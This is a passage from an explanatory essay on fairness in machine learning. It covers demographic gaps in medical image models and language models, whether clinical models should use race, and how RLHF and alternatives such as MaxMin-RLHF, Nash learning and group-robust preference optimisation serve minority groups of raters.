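A lower error rate may not even benefit the group as a whole. Suppose that among 1,000 women, the pooled model misses 5 cancers and gives 40 false alarms, while the women's own model misses 15 and gives 20. The women's own model satisfies the rationality condition because it makes 35 errors instead of 45. But if a missed cancer does as much harm as ten false alarms, the women's own model does 170 units of harm instead of 90. This utility mismatch arises because the guarantee counts both kinds of error equally. A hospital could avoid it by replacing the error rate in both conditions with a weighted cost, if it knew the right weights for each group.

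Patients sometimes want a particular prediction rather than an accurate one. If a risk score decides who gets a scarce treatment, each patient benefits from a high score, and a group may prefer a model that overstates its risk. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that accuracy can mislead if the label is a poor substitute for what matters. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* cites a widely used algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted healthcare costs, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill.

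### Should the model know a patient's race?

One argument against using race as an input is that it often stands in for poverty, access to care or other social conditions. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that including it can make differences in health look like the result of something nobody can change, and distract from their real causes. In the kidney data, including race also made predictions worse for some patients.

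Stating a patient's race and sex can also affect the accuracy of general-purpose language models. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. With a basic prompt, there were ten significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. When the prompt asked the models to reason step by step, there were none, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two prompts. Black patients were the racial group with lower accuracy in four of the ten differences. With four racial groups, two or three would be expected by chance, so this is only slight evidence of a particular bias against Black patients.

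An image model can infer a patient's race even when race is left out of its inputs, so patients can't keep their race from the model by declining to state it. Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to identify patients' race from X-rays, and the radiologists did little better than guessing. But CheXzero's internal representation distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.78.

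Researchers disagree about whether this causes the gaps between groups. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest fairness gaps, which suggests that they use race or sex as a shortcut. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the part of each model's representation that a simple linear rule could use to predict race. AUC fell by 0.0015 on average, and the racial gap barely changed in the six models where they remeasured it, going from 0.071 to 0.070. When they also removed signals of two heart conditions, the gap grew to 0.079.

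Their method leaves more complicated traces of race in place, and they did not retrain the underlying models, so a shortcut could survive. But their result is a good reason to doubt that deleting race from a model will make it fair. It also suggests that race adds little to the accuracy of these X-ray models. Age matters more because it is closely related to many chest diseases, and removing its signal reduced accuracy about eight times as much.

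Some evidence suggests that using group information can help. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, a study of two types of heart failure, found that altering the training images and adding demographic details and other illnesses as inputs improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps between groups. Because the study made these changes together, the improvements may not be due to including race and sex. When Yang and colleagues named the patient's group in CheXzero's prompt, the gaps narrowed for "lung opacity" and "no finding", but not for pneumonia.

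A hospital without demographic records could instead use the method in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), which divides people into groups without that information and trains a classifier for each, so that every group prefers its own classifier. However, these groups don't necessarily match race or sex, so the guarantee may not protect Black women as a group.

Suriyakumar and colleagues would use race in a clinical model only when there is evidence that it improves predictions. That rule seems right for X-rays on present evidence, which supports using age much more strongly than using race. They would still have hospitals record race and tell patients that it is used to check the model, not to make predictions about them. Without those records, a hospital that leaves race out of its model cannot find out whether the model misses more disease in Black women.

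## Language models trained on majority preferences

Many requests to a chatbot have no correct answer, whereas a hospital can check a model's diagnosis against what turned out to be wrong with the patient. Developers therefore train language models on people's opinions of the models' answers. If a small group wants something different from most of the people giving these opinions, the model may never learn to provide it.

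### From choices to a single score

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe it in three steps:

1. The developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers, and human raters pick the one they prefer from each pair. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score.
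3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into choices:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, 20% prefer answer B, and everybody always picks their favourite. The formula fits these choices best if A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. This gap describes one imaginary person who likes A better but picks B a fifth of the time. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical" user.

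What the minority gets then depends on the penalty in step 3. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the tuned model gives A with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.39/k))

where k is the strength of the penalty. With k = 1, the model gives A 80% of the time, which matches the raters. With k = 0.5 it gives A 94% of the time, and with k = 0.1 practically always. If there is no penalty, even a tiny majority is enough. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that the model will then always give the answer that slightly more than half of the raters prefer. The paper proposes giving each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's share of the population.

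### When the minority cares more

A choice between two answers does not record how much the rater cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives the example of low-income students, who are a minority but care a lot about information on Pell Grants (a form of US student aid). Preference training gives their wishes too little weight.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of students value a general answer at 0.1 and an answer about Pell Grants at 0, while the other 20% value the general answer at 0 and the Pell Grant answer at 1. Average utility is 0.08 if everyone gets the general answer and 0.20 if everyone gets the Pell Grant answer, so the answer the minority prefers is better on average.

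Whether the raters' choices reveal this depends on how consistent those choices are. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores equal to that person's utilities multiplied by a number β (beta). A high β means that people nearly always pick the answer they prefer, even when the preference is slight.

| β | Majority picks its favourite | Minority picks its favourite | General answer's share of all choices |
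|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 47% |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 73% | almost 100% | 58% |
| No random choices | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Randomness in people's choices helps the minority here, because people who hardly care choose almost at random and their choices mostly cancel out, while people who care a lot choose consistently. If everybody always picks their favourite, the choices don't show how strongly anyone prefers it, and the general answer wins easily.

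### How far below the best average

Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by what they call distortion:

distortion = highest possible average utility ÷ average utility under the trained model

In the example, a model that always gives the general answer has a distortion of 0.20/0.08 = 2.5. They study the worst case over all populations, assuming utilities lie between 0 and 1, everybody has the same β, and the developer has unlimited comparisons.

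Some distortion is unavoidable. In the example with β = 5, the two answers are almost tied, and a minority of 19.9% would make the tie exact. Suppose there are also many general answers, all equally good, and only one answer about Pell Grants. Every comparison is then a coin toss across the population, so no amount of data reveals which answer is the valuable one. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can do better than guess. Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that the worst-case distortion of any such method is at least

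(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

The lower bound is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons.

RLHF does worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about β when β is large, even without a penalty or limit on how far the model can move. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

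Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since shown, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, that the exponential loss comes from having raters compare answers unlike those the original model tends to write. If the compared answers come from the original model, and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. They conclude that RLHF does not usually fail just because users disagree.

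That is reassuring about the average but not about any particular group. The figures also describe the worst case, and real populations may be much easier to serve.

### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues are concerned with the groups. They prove what they call an impossibility result. Even with unlimited data, the parameters of a single reward model differ from the right ones for a distinctive group by at least

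ε × (1 − the group's share of raters) ÷ (4D)

where ε measures how far the group's preferences stand out from everybody else's and D limits the size of the numbers that describe an answer. With two groups that make up 80% and 20% of raters, the bound is four times as large for the minority. It follows that the tuned model falls short of the best model for that group. But if two groups want opposite answers to the same question, any model that treats them alike will fall short for at least one of them, including the model that Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

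MaxMin-RLHF first learns a reward model for each group of raters, without labels showing which raters belong to which group. The developer must choose the number of groups and know which choices came from the same rater.

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best explains that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own raters, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.

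The developer then tunes one language model for everybody. At each step, the method calculates the average reward for each group and adjusts the model to raise the lowest one. This applies the worst-group objective to satisfaction instead of error.

A weakness of this approach is that comparisons only show differences between scores. If the developer added a large constant to every score in one group's reward model, the model would fit the group's choices equally well, but the group would never count as the least satisfied. The raters' choices therefore can't determine which group is worst off, and the developer has to decide how to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

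### How large was the gain?

In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, so MaxMin-RLHF could satisfy the minority with little loss to the majority.

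A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different tastes. In the first pair, when both groups had the same number of raters, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

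The next table gives the share of comparisons in which the tuned model's answers beat the original model's, judged by the second group's preferences.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | One reward model, equal numbers | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The increase from 45.1% to 60.0% is a relative gain of a third, the largest in the table. The gain was a little over a fifth for the other two pairs. The first group in each pair also did slightly better.

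Much of this gain came from balanced data, since a single reward model trained on equal numbers of raters from each group already provided between 46% and 80% of it. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe learning the separate reward models from 30 raters in each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the gains are 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 7 points.

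The groups were also artificial. In the GPT-2 test, a sentiment classifier and a rule about length stood in for people. In the larger test, GPT-4 simulated the raters, following instructions about which answers to prefer, and then judged the results. The method sorted all of these raters into the right groups after four rounds. Real people would be harder to sort because their tastes vary within any group and overlap between groups.

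### Training with known groups

If the developer already knows the groups, the sorting step is unnecessary. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add the rater's group to the prompt and train the language model directly on the comparisons. As in other worst-group methods, training gives more weight to groups that the model serves badly. Because the prompt names the group, the finished model can give different groups different answers, which MaxMin-RLHF does not do.

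They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with an ordinary version of the same training, the method lowered the highest group loss, raised accuracy for the worst-served group and narrowed the gaps between groups. It put extra weight on two groups that the model had served badly from the start. If the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China, so the worst-served groups were not the smallest.

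The survey answers came from real people, but the training treated each country's most common answer as the preferred one. An Egyptian who disagreed with most other Egyptians had no influence on the model. Protecting countries from a global majority can still leave minorities within each country unprotected.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-off group may be too conservative and lower average performance, so they include a setting that balances the worst group's performance against the average. They also found that their method has little advantage over ordinary training when groups are equal in size and equally hard to learn.

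### Tests with real preferences

Two studies from 2026 use ratings or choices from thousands of real people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group, and a user who belongs to several groups gets a combination of their mixes. The guarantee compares each group's welfare with what the group would get from the best single mix of answers for its members. In the worst case, each group's guarantee matches the best possible one for a whole population, and it is much better when members of a group share a favourite. As with other multi-group guarantees, the data needed depends much more on the size of the smallest group than on the number of groups.

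The test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each person contributed one simulated comparison. The groups were defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home, and one more group included everybody.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Separate mixes by group | 1.08 |
| A coffee chosen at random | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

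Training for the whole population raised average welfare above that of a random choice, but lowered welfare for several groups. The worst-off group would have done better with no training. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to a science question while playing different people. The group-based method again did best, scoring 1.07 (lower is better) against 1.36 for Nash learning, but choosing at random did worst, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

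Neither test involved training a language model, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing answers to every possible question. Brodkey and colleagues also picked groups partly for having tastes that differed from the average, which favours a method that uses groups.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analysed real choices that 2,387 people made between pairs of chatbot answers in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They described each answer by 15 features, estimated how much each person valued each feature, and calculated each person's welfare under several ways of combining these preferences. They counted a person as harmed if a model did worse for that person than picking between the two answers at random.

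RLHF harmed some people, and so did the model with the highest average welfare, so better measurement of people's preferences would not protect everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues then set a minimum level of welfare for everyone. This removed the worst harms but lowered average welfare, and raising the minimum lowered it further. The loss was caused by a few people whose preferences conflicted most with everybody else's. Removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off.

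These results depend on the estimated preferences, and 15 features can't capture everything people want from an answer. Still, the results suggest that protecting the least satisfied people involves a real trade-off, which comes from a few people.

### Whom should the model serve?

Chakraborty and colleagues justify their max-min rule with an egalitarian principle from social choice theory, that society should maximise the lowest utility anybody gets. The rule protects a minority however small it is. The egalitarian argument is strongest when everyone has to use the same model and the groups' wishes are compatible, as in the GPT-2 test.

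Because the max-min rule ignores group size, it also allows a tiny group with extreme demands to determine the model's answers. Suppose 99% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.4, while 1% value A at 0 and B at 0.3. The rule always gives B, because the small group is worse off than the majority under either answer and prefers B. Choosing B over A lowers average utility from 0.99 to 0.40 and gives 1% of users a gain of 0.3.

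A max-min rule gives the most influence to the group that is hardest to please, which may not be the group with the most to gain. In the Pell Grant example, the general answer is worth at most 0.1 to the majority, so the majority is easily the least satisfied group. The rule would give the general answer 91% of the time, leaving both groups with a utility of 0.09 and the low-income students with little of what they need. Groups would also have a reason to pretend to be dissatisfied.

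Maximising average welfare avoids this because it counts everybody equally and gives a strong need more weight than a mild preference, so the Pell Grant answer wins. On this view, the minority loses because ordinary preference training fails to maximise average welfare. The average also depends on who the raters are. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports better results from raters chosen or weighted to match the population than from the full, unweighted pool.

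A method that accounts for how strongly people feel has to measure it, and asking them invites exaggeration. Recording only their choices removes that temptation. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, nobody can gain by misreporting to RLHF if raters always pick their favourite. They also show that a rule giving each person a fixed chance to decide, which RLHF can resemble, may lose almost all of the possible welfare when a small group strongly prefers one option and a large majority slightly prefers another. They did not find this pattern in their four datasets, so the Pell Grant problem may be less common than the theory allows.

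One compromise is to maximise average welfare while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum level. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) takes this approach. A modest minimum limits how much a group with extreme demands can influence the model, but the developer still has to choose that minimum and measure welfare on a scale that makes it meaningful.

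Giving people different models, or different answers from one model, avoids much of the conflict. If low-income students get the Pell Grant answer and everybody else gets the general one, average utility rises to 0.28, higher than with any single answer, and nobody is worse off. *PAFO* (2026) does this by training a reward model on everyone's data and then fine-tuning a copy for each minority group on that group's data.

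Tailoring answers to a user's group works only if the system knows which group the user belongs to. A low-income student who hasn't mentioned their income would get the general answer. Small groups also provide little data for training a model of their own, and people whose preferences differ from the rest of their group can still get answers that don't suit them.

Some decisions also affect many people. Wojtowicz and colleagues' other datasets include choices about who should receive a donated kidney and where to send donated food. A hospital can't follow a different allocation rule for each person. Personal answers seem best for advice that affects only the person asking. For shared decisions, an average with a floor is easier to defend than a strict max-min rule, because it lets the developer limit what everyone else gives up.
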